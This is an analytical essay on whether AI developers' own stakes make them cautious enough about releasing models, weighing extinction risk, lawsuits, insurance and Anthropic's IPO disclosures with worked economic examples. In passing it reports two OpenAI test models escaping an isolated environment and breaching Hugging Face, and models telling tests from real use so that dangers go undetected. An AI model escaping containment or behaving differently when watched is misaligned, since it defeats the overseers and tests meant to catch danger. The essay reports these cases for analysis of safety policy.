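# Do AI developers' own stakes make them cautious enough about releasing models?

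## The release decision and the argument from self-interest

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, analyse data and increasingly carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Once a company has trained such a model, it has to decide whether, when and on what terms to release it, which means making it usable outside the company in any form. Release can bring large benefits, but it can also help a criminal break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and the model may act in ways nobody intended.

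Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most risk management of this kind remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Some commentators find this arrangement tolerable because, they argue, a developer would lose a lot in a disaster it caused and will therefore be careful. Whether they are right depends on how much the developer would lose compared with everyone else.

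### Forms of release, and which of them a company can undo

Even when a company keeps a model to itself, its staff test it, write code with it and use it to build the next model. The company can switch the model off whenever it likes, but internal use still carries some risk for outsiders. In the summer of 2026, two models under test at OpenAI broke out of an isolated testing environment, gained access to the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

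In a restricted release, a developer gives a model to selected users first, or only to them, or blocks some of what it can do. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, initially offering it to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of the model's capabilities, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. The company knows who the few users are and can end their access.

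Companies sell access to many commercial models as a service. They keep the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) on computers they own or rent, and customers send in requests. This gives the company a good deal of control. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company can also withdraw a model entirely. Anthropic has warned investors that unexpected capabilities may come to light only after deployment, and that it may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Withdrawal prevents only future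 use, because users keep any instructions or code the model has already given them.

When a company releases a model with open weights, it publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Copies soon end up on machines the company cannot access. The company can take down its download page and publish a better-behaved successor, but it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

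A company can widen access to a model in stages, from internal use to open weights, and it can reverse every stage except the last. This is a reason for release caution, which means delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of the harm it might do. A company that waits can still release the model later, but it loses the sales it would have made in the meantime, and users lose the benefits they would have had.

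### External costs and the risk threshold

Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost. Barnes (2024) applied the idea to AI companies in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, and compared them with chemical firms that pollute rivers and large banks whose failure endangers the financial system. A factory owner who pays nothing for polluting a river will pollute more than the town downstream would accept. Owners internalise the cost when they bear it themselves, for example through a fine, a court award or living downstream, and so take it into account when deciding how much to pollute.

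Unlike ordinary pollution, an AI catastrophe may never happen, so comparing the developer's position with society's requires probabilities. A decision-maker's risk threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which it prefers to wait. A developer that collects much of the gain from a release and bears little of the possible loss will have too high a threshold, accepting a greater probability of catastrophe than society would.

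### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relying on developers' self-interest has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would hurt the developer too. Its owners, managers and engineers live in the same world as everyone else, and their shares would lose their value.
2. Lawsuits and regulation would make the developer pay for lesser harms. Victims can sue, and legislators tend to respond to a serious incident with rules that cost the industry money.
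3. The developer's staff would resist a reckless release. Many of them worry about AI risk themselves, and the company depends on their skills.
4. The developer's risk threshold therefore lies close to society's.

These pressures apply in different cases. Developers' fear of a catastrophe that would harm them too matters most when the disaster would be so large that nobody escapes it. Lawsuits matter only if the company survives to be sued, and only up to what it can pay. Staff can object to any kind of release, provided that they see the danger in time and managers listen. A developer may sincerely fear a catastrophe but still fear it too little, so even if all three pressures are real, someone must still show that together they produce roughly the right amount of caution.

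### Who has made the argument

Matthew Barnett gave the fullest statement of the argument from self-interest in June 2024, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum replying to the guide by Barnes. He rejected the comparison with polluters because an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, falls on the developer as well as on society. He therefore found it unclear that a fully rational and informed developer would have any incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main trouble was a "knowledge problem", in which nobody can easily predict the long-term effects of deploying AI widely, and developers may act unwisely out of ignorance. A tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, could correct an external cost, but the remedy for ignorance is research into how AI is likely to unfold.

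Barnett went further a year later, in a comment on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*. The essay describes a coordination problem in which everyone might privately want caution, but nobody wants to urge it while others surge ahead. (Sharpe uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the smartest humans across essentially all domains.) Barnett disputed this, using a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a planner weighs faster growth in consumption against a one-time chance of extinction and stops where more risk is no longer worth the extra growth. He argued that extinction would kill the engineers and investors along with everyone else, and that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread widely. He added that the companies hold billions of dollars in equity "that vaporizes if a catastrophic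 failure occurs". He concluded that each company's private calculation "already contains a big slice of the social calculus". He attributed any apparent racing to different estimates of the risk and different weights on growth.

Barnett's model assumes a social planner who counts everyone's gains and losses, so it cannot show that a private company would count them too, which is the point in dispute. His argument therefore depends on the "big slice", which he does not quantify. His reasoning also fits extinction much better than it fits smaller disasters. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, or an epidemic that kills a few million people, would leave most of the engineers and investors alive and might not wipe out the company's equity.

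For disasters of that size, the argument has to rely on courts and customers. The most prominent advocate of this version is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. "First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe," he said of the developers in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, adding that he thought the risks were manageable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Sacks replied on X that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should go ahead and slow down, and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission (The Tribune, *If they can't do it, step aside*). In the same post, which Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reproduces at greater length, he told them that caution was in their interest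 because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and because the market already punished models that behaved unpredictably.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI rather than official approval. He accepts transparency and audit standards if the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He does not claim that a developer's risk threshold matches society's. He regards fears of human extinction as overblown and treats safety as a manufacturer's basic duty. He also admits in his post, "I don't see what you see in the lab", which is awkward because it leaves the estimate of the danger to the party that earns money from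 the release.

Anthropic has put a commercial version of the argument to investors. On 26 October 2026 it published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which describes its business, finances and risks to potential buyers (The Straits Times, *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*). Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, by Boston 25 News's count. One is that models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to the company's reputation. In a draft that Reuters saw a month earlier, Anthropic called building reliable and secure AI a collective responsibility and added "that the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Amodei made much the same case in 2025, when he said that businesses want models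 that are easy to control and understand (Semafor, 2025, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*).

The reward is uncertain even by Anthropic's own account. Wang and Soni report that in the same draft, the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, attributed its revenue to new models, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Customers therefore pay for releases as well as for safety. The safety they want is a model that does what they ask, which protects other people only when the customer doesn't mean to harm them. In the public version, Anthropic offers no assurance that it will achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, a statement highlighted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence either way, because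 companies word their risk factors broadly to protect themselves against later claims by shareholders, and a company with shares to sell has a strong incentive to present safety as good business.

Employees of the leading developers have signed an open letter on slowing frontier AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety among the signatories, and quotes Anthropic's statement that its chief executive and several co-founders signed as well. Concern about the risk evidently reaches the top of both companies. But the signatories hope to work with the US government and other developers on tools that would make a slowdown possible, which is a weaker commitment than promising to block a release by their own employer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes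 that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

### An illustrative case, and what "adequate" would mean

An example with invented figures can show how much self-interest would be enough. Suppose that a developer can release a model now or in six months. Releasing it now earns the developer an extra $10 billion and gives the public another $10 billion in benefits. It also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion. The developer could remove that risk by spending the six months on further testing and repair. For scale, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to The Straits Times.

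Society as a whole, developer included, gains $20 billion from the early release and expects to lose *p* times $16,000 billion. It should wait if

*p* × 16,000 > 20, that is, if *p* > 20/16,000 = 0.125%,

or one chance in 800. At a probability of 0.05% the expected loss is $8 billion, and early release is worth it. At 1% the expected loss is $160 billion, eight times the gain. The calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to its average. A society that dislikes large gambles would set the threshold lower, and no agreed price exists for human extinction, which the example leaves out.

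The developer, by contrast, gains $10 billion and loses only the part of the catastrophe that it would bear itself. If that part is *L* billion dollars, the developer's threshold is 10/*L*, which equals society's when *L* is 8,000. *L* need only be half of society's loss because the developer collects only half of the gain. If the developer bore all $16 trillion, its threshold would fall to 0.0625% and it would hold back releases that society ought to want. If it bore nothing, it would release the model however likely the catastrophe was. In this example, then, the argument from self-interest amounts to the claim that the threat to the developer's life and fortune, the lawsuits, the regulation and the objections of its staff together deter it about as much as a loss of $8 trillion would.

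Even that would not be enough unless the developer also judged the danger correctly. A company with the right threshold will release in good conscience if it believes that *p* is 0.05% when the true figure is 0.5%. Such mistakes are easy to make. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed before release. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

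The incentive must also restrain every developer that can build such a model, including one that fears a rival will release first. The public loses the same $16 trillion whichever company is responsible. If nine developers would wait at any risk above 0.125% but a tenth developer would release at 5%, the public faces the 5% risk.

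## Sharing in the catastrophe: the developer's own life and family

The people who decide on a release could die in a catastrophe they caused, and so could their children. Barnett's argument relies mainly on this risk. How much the risk restrains them depends on how likely a catastrophe is to reach them personally and on what they gain from the release.

### What the risk costs one executive

Economists price small risks of death by what people will pay to avoid them. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million and can expect to save one life. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts it at around $10 million for a 40-year-old American.

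Suppose that a release adds a 1 in 500 chance of a pandemic that kills 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. An executive who is as vulnerable as everyone else would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in it. The release therefore adds 1/500 × 1/1,000, or 2 in a million, to the executive's risk of death. At $10 million per life, that added risk is equivalent to a cost of $20. The expected toll is 8 million divided by 500, or 16,000 deaths, which is equivalent to $160 billion at the same value per life.

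The table shows how these figures change if the disaster is larger and its probability stays at 1 in 500. The fourth column is for an executive who values the lives of four relatives as much as their own.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Executive's added risk of death | Cost to the executive | Cost with four relatives | Expected deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 2 in a million | $20 | $100 | 16,000 |
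| 800 million | 200 in a million | $2,000 | $10,000 | 1.6 million |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 2,000 in a million | $20,000 | $100,000 | 16 million |

The gains from a release can easily exceed these costs. If the executive owns $1 billion of the company's shares and releasing on schedule raises their value by 1%, the executive gains $10 million. That is 500 times the cost of the extinction risk and 500,000 times the cost of the pandemic risk. Even an engineer with $5 million in shares gains $50,000. Both may also gain standing in their field, which is harder to value in dollars.

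These comparisons somewhat understate the executive's stake, because rich people will pay more than $10 million per life for their own safety. Suppose the executive values their own life at $1 billion. The pandemic risk then costs them $2,000 and the extinction risk $2 million, still well below the $10 million gain. The gain would exceed the cost even if the release were *certain* to cause the pandemic, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would cost only $1 million. A rich person can also lower the risk further by retreating to a remote house or paying for early treatment.

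Most executives would refuse to cause 8 million deaths for money, out of conscience or fear of prison or ruin, and hardly at all because they might catch the disease. If the pandemic wiped out the company, the executive would lose $1 billion in shares. A 1 in 500 chance of that is an expected loss of $2 million, a thousand times the cost of the risk to the executive's life. But that loss depends on whether anyone holds the company responsible, and it would be the same $1 billion whether 8 million people died or 80 million. Personal danger therefore adds very little to the developer's other reasons for caution in any disaster that most people survive.

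### When nobody survives

A remote house would not save a developer from human extinction, and the developer would lose as much as anyone else. A selfish developer should therefore be about as careful as an average selfish person.

If everyone also gained equally from the release, this would make the developer as careful as people now alive could want. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 500 chance of extinction, which costs each person $20,000. Everyone, including the developer, should want the release if it brings each person $30,000 in benefits and refuse it if it brings each person $10,000. Multiplying the costs and benefits by 8 billion people doesn't change which is larger. Population also cancels out of the simplest version of Jones's model, because each person gets the same growth and bears the same loss. Barnett could therefore treat a model of what a social planner should do as a rough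 guide to what a company would do.

However, people do not gain equally from a particular release. Suppose it is worth $10 to the average person and $10 million to the executive. If the average person values their life at $10 million, they should accept at most a one in a million chance of extinction. If the executive values theirs at $1 billion, they should accept up to a 1 in 100 chance. The executive should therefore accept a risk up to 10,000 times higher, even though the same disaster would kill them both and the executive values their own life a hundred times more.

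Barnett may well be right that the main benefits of AI as a whole will spread widely over several decades. But a developer usually has to decide whether to release one model now or some months later, and much of what it gains by releasing early is customers, investment and prestige, which it does not share with the public.

A selfish person also gives no weight to people who have not been born. The mathematician Olle Häggström shows how much this can matter in his essay *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A one in a million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If one also counts the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in the future, an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Häggström prefers not to rest his case on that figure, because critics have attacked counting hypothetical future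 lives and he sees no need to argue about the distant future when AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years. Yet even if a future person counted for only a thousandth as much as a living one, the expected loss would be equivalent to about 10 million lives rather than 8,000. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations will therefore want developers to be more careful than an average selfish person would be.

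### Why people who care about humanity might still go ahead

This gap can appear even when developers aren't selfish. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written primarily by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, examines why people with ordinary values would deploy a system they knew might end humanity. It argues that the personal downside of the risk can be small compared with the benefit, "even for a person who cares unusually much about the future of humanity".

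In one of her examples, someone must choose between deploying the largest model yet built and trying to call off the project. They believe that models will become a threat to humanity at some unknown scale, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model has reached it. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as they value their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy.

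The person in this example has judged the risk honestly and would hate to see humanity die out. They would act differently only if they valued humanity's survival far more than their own success, and Grace doubts that most people do. She notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. Her evidence is indirect, since giving to charity differs in many ways from stopping a project that might kill one's own family, but the example assumes only that the person is ordinarily ambitious.

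Customers may reason in the same way. Another of her characters can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The character believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and is troubled by this, but still hires the AI lawyer because one purchase adds very little to the problem. A developer cannot count on such customers to reward it for caution about extinction.

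Grace also expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it, which considerably reduces developers' personal exposure. An executive who releases a model at 55 collects the gains within a few years and may die of other causes before the harm arrives. Their children would still be exposed, so for distant disasters, concern for family is a stronger reason for caution than the executive's own survival. Grace adds that anyone who expects others to deploy such systems anyway has even less reason to hold back.

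### How much risk money can justify

An executive who already has plenty of money may not want to risk death for more of it. Jones shows that whether someone would accept that risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so there is no limit to how much wellbeing money can buy. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

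In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year it runs. A planner weighs another year of growth against the lives at risk. The planner should let the AI run as long as

value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption < growth rate ÷ extinction risk.

The right-hand side is 10%/1% = 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a typical person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, the left-hand side rises because they have more to live for and need extra money less. The planner stops when the left-hand side reaches 10.

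With log utility, the left-hand side rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries an accumulated extinction risk of 33%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, published by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says "the surprising thing here" is that people with these preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the accumulated risk is 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and the planner should never start, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures as illustrations.

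His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction a planner should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
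| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a modest gamble, because there is a limit to how much extra money can improve a life. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because the years gained directly offset the years lost.

Jones's planner acts for everybody, but the same utility functions can describe one rich executive. Suppose the executive consumes 100 times the American average and could double that by accepting a risk of extinction. With log utility, they should accept a risk of up to 6%, or about 1 in 16. With γ at 2, they should accept no more than 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400, because they already have nearly all the wellbeing that money can buy. Even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only about 1 in 700 in that case, so no amount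 of money should persuade them to accept the 1 in 500 chance of extinction from the earlier example.

This is good support for Barnett. Jones remarks that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for higher consumption, and he finds the results for log utility unappealing. But the support covers only extinction, since with γ at 2 the same executive would still accept the pandemic's 2 in a million risk in return for a 0.14% increase in consumption. The argument also assumes that the executive wants consumption. People who keep building companies long after they have more money than they can spend presumably want something else, such as influence or a place in history, and nobody has shown that the appeal of those diminishes as quickly as the appeal of more consumption.

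### The hope of a much longer life

Many people in the field hope that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would cure diseases and reverse ageing. That hope gives a selfish person a reason other than money to gamble. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the choice from the standpoint of people now alive and compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

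He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97%.

If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These limits compare launching at once with never launching, so they are a poor guide for a developer who could wait. Bostrom's later models therefore let safety research reduce the risk over time, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by half each year, the best course is to wait 2.6 years. If it starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the best course is to launch immediately.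 That remains true when he discounts the future by 3% a year, makes life after the launch twice as good, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they have.

Under his assumptions, someone with an average of 40 years left has about a 1.25% chance of dying during a six-month delay like the one in the previous section's example. If they expect a successful launch to give them 1,400 years, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points. They would not wait to remove a 1 in 500 risk. Few releases could plausibly bring a cure for ageing six months closer, so the calculation matters mainly for the most advanced systems, which are also the most likely to threaten everybody's life.

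The prospect of a longer life does not by itself make a developer more reckless than other selfish people of the same age and health, because they would share the benefit. But it does show that selfish people in general may accept very high risks. Love for one's family does not clearly make people more cautious. People who want their grandchildren to grow up have a reason to wait, but people who want to save their ageing parents have a reason to hurry, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. He also notes that participants in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", though he leaves such differences out of his models.

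Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers have the finished system to work on and can make it safer fast. A selfish developer who believed the danger was large, and that a pause would reduce it, should therefore pause. Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, and he warns that his results do not imply particular policies. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want the world not to end, and Bostrom agreed that they have such preferences. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

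At least some of the people running AI companies believe the danger is large. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei put the existential risk from AI at between 10% and 25% in a 2023 interview, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both men have continued to build more capable models. Their conduct shows that people can expect a substantial chance of dying in a catastrophe and still continue the work that might cause it. It does not prove that they care little about their own lives, since they may think their own companies reduce the risk.

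A risk that seems tolerable once can become intolerable if repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

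### The Trinity test

Scientists have once before had to decide whether to go ahead with something that, as far as some of them knew, might kill everyone, including themselves. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, detonated the first one in New Mexico in the Trinity test. Some of its physicists had worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton took the danger seriously at one point, while Hans Bethe dismissed it.

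Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, apparently as early as 1943, and the project's scientists were satisfied that it would not. In their surviving account, written with Cloyd Marvin, they calculated that the heated air would always lose energy to radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Where they lacked data, they deliberately assumed the more dangerous case. They still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

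The report containing this warning dates from August 1946, a year after the test, though Häggström tells the story as if the physicists had read it before they set off the bomb. Their evidence in July 1945 may have been weaker. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to reassure Fermi about the much larger hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to stress the contrast. Bethe remembered no such doubt. In a 1991 interview, which the user undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, he said that Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest".

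Most of the scientists probably thought the chance of disaster was negligible, and they were working in the middle of a war. Trinity is therefore weak evidence that people will knowingly gamble with their lives. It is better evidence of how people at risk decide that they know enough. The danger to themselves and their families gave the scientists good reason to check the calculation, and they did. But those who judged whether the answer was good enough were themselves working toward the test, and they went ahead without experiments that could have settled the question. In March 1946, before an underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman complained to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

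Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but that fully understanding the risks required more research. The company's staff would have shared in any resulting catastrophe, but it released the model without waiting for that research.

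## Fear of being sued, and the limit on what a company can pay

Most people would survive a large cyberattack or a pandemic like COVID-19, and survivors can sue. Sacks relies on the threat of such lawsuits. Court awards make a developer bear the cost of the harm it causes, but how much of that cost it bears depends on how often victims would win and how much the developer could lose.

### From harm to payment

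Suppose that criminals use a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer bears the cost only if a claim gets through five stages:

1. Someone entitled to compensation sues. The patients' families could, but courts often turn away people who lost only money, such as a supplier whose orders dried up. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue.
2. The plaintiff proves that the model contributed to the harm. The developer can reply that the criminals were to blame, or that they could have done the same with another model.
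3. The plaintiff proves that the developer was at fault or that its product was defective. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability it pays however careful it was, although product-liability law usually still requires a defect.
4. The court sets damages that match the harm.
5. The developer pays, from its own money or through an insurer.

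A claim with an 80% chance at each of the first four stages would end in full damages only 41% of the time. Before a release, the developer can therefore expect lawsuits over a catastrophe to cost it

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*),

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *q* the chance that a court holds the developer liable, *H* the harm and *W* the most that the company can pay. The last term is whichever of *H* and *W* is smaller, because nobody can collect more than the company has.

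### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that judgment-proof parties spend too little on preventing accidents and do too many risky things. Someone who owns $1 million and might cause $10 million of harm will treat that harm as a $1 million loss, since a court cannot take the other $9 million.

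The catastrophe in the running example costs $16 trillion, one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company is likely to be able to pay damages on that scale. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, 19 November 2026 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

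Suppose that *W* is $1.3 trillion and that a court is certain to hold the developer liable. Releasing the model now still earns an extra $10 billion, so the developer waits only if

*p* × 1,300 > 10, that is, if *p* > 10/1,300 = 0.77%.

That is about six times society's threshold of 0.125%. If the developer has only an even chance of being held liable, it waits only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1.5%. Even if the victims took everything the developer has, at least $14.7 trillion of the loss would remain uncompensated. Because the developer can lose at most $1.3 trillion, it has no financial reason to prefer a $16 trillion catastrophe to one ten times as large.

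Market value is a reasonable measure of how much shareholders could lose to lawsuits, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth, but victims might collect far less. Much of that value reflects expected profits, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations before any court ruled. Mowshowitz, reading the prospectus, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. The share sale and a private placement then brought in over $107 billion, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), but the company also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to partners such as Amazon and Google. In a bankruptcy, those partners could compete with the victims for the remaining assets.

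The table shows the risk above which fear of lawsuits alone would make the developer wait. The last row assumes that the catastrophe has already wiped out everything except the $238 billion in cash.

| Most that lawsuits can take (*W*) | Liability certain | Even chance of liability | 1 in 10 chance of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 trillion (all the harm) | 0.06% | 0.125% | 0.6% |
| $1.3 trillion | 0.77% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
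| $238 billion | 4.2% | 8.4% | 42% |

A falling share price also weakens the deterrent. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) puts Anthropic's market value at $1.2 trillion one day after its debut. At that value, the first threshold in the middle row rises to 0.83%.

Individual owners can protect some of their wealth from lawsuits against the company by selling shares. Shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, and victims can rarely recover the proceeds of shares already sold. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares a day after the debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Most of the founders' wealth was still at stake, since the seven of them held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150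 billion at the offer price.

Shavell found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability when a defendant's assets are limited. Suppose that six months of testing would cut the risk from 1.2% to 0.6%, instead of removing it. Society should wait, because the testing saves an expected $96 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for a catastrophe even after testing, so waiting reduces its expected liability by only 0.6% of $1.3 trillion, or $7.8 billion, which is less than the $10 billion it gains by releasing now. Under a negligence rule, a developer that tests properly owes nothing even if a catastrophe happens. Waiting then saves it 1.2% of $1.3 trillion, or $15.6 billion, so it waits. But this works only if courts can tell what proper testing would have been, in a field where the methods change every few months.

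### Insurance

Insurance could raise the amount available to victims. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also said it might be unable to get some AI coverage on reasonable terms or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses", as quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

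Insurers' conduct supports this warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for about 0.002% of a $16 trillion loss. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. Neither kind suits a general-purpose model whose developer cannot foresee all its uses.

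The market for AI insurance may grow. The National Law Review compares it to cyber insurance, where insurers first added exclusions to ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber policies. Bloomberg Law expects many severe losses to be insurable, such as unauthorised transactions by an AI agent or an attack that spreads through a shared supplier.

A developer without insurance bears its own losses until its money runs out, so it is not necessarily less careful than an insured one. Insurance gives it more reason to be careful if the premium rises with the risk it takes, or if the insurer insists on safety tests. But as Shavell noted, people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have little reason to buy full cover, because they would be paying premiums for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

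### Harms that a company can afford

Liability works much better for smaller disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, a figure Friedman also uses for comparison. If the early release in the running example risked a disaster of that size, society should wait if the probability of disaster was above 16% (20/125). A developer with an even chance of having to pay would also wait above 16% (10/62.5). If it were certain to have to pay, it would wait above 8% and hold back some releases that society ought to want.

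AI companies could realistically face large awards. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic helped fund the settlement from its own resources. The authors could identify the books and the company that copied them, but victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would find it harder to trace their losses to a particular AI company.

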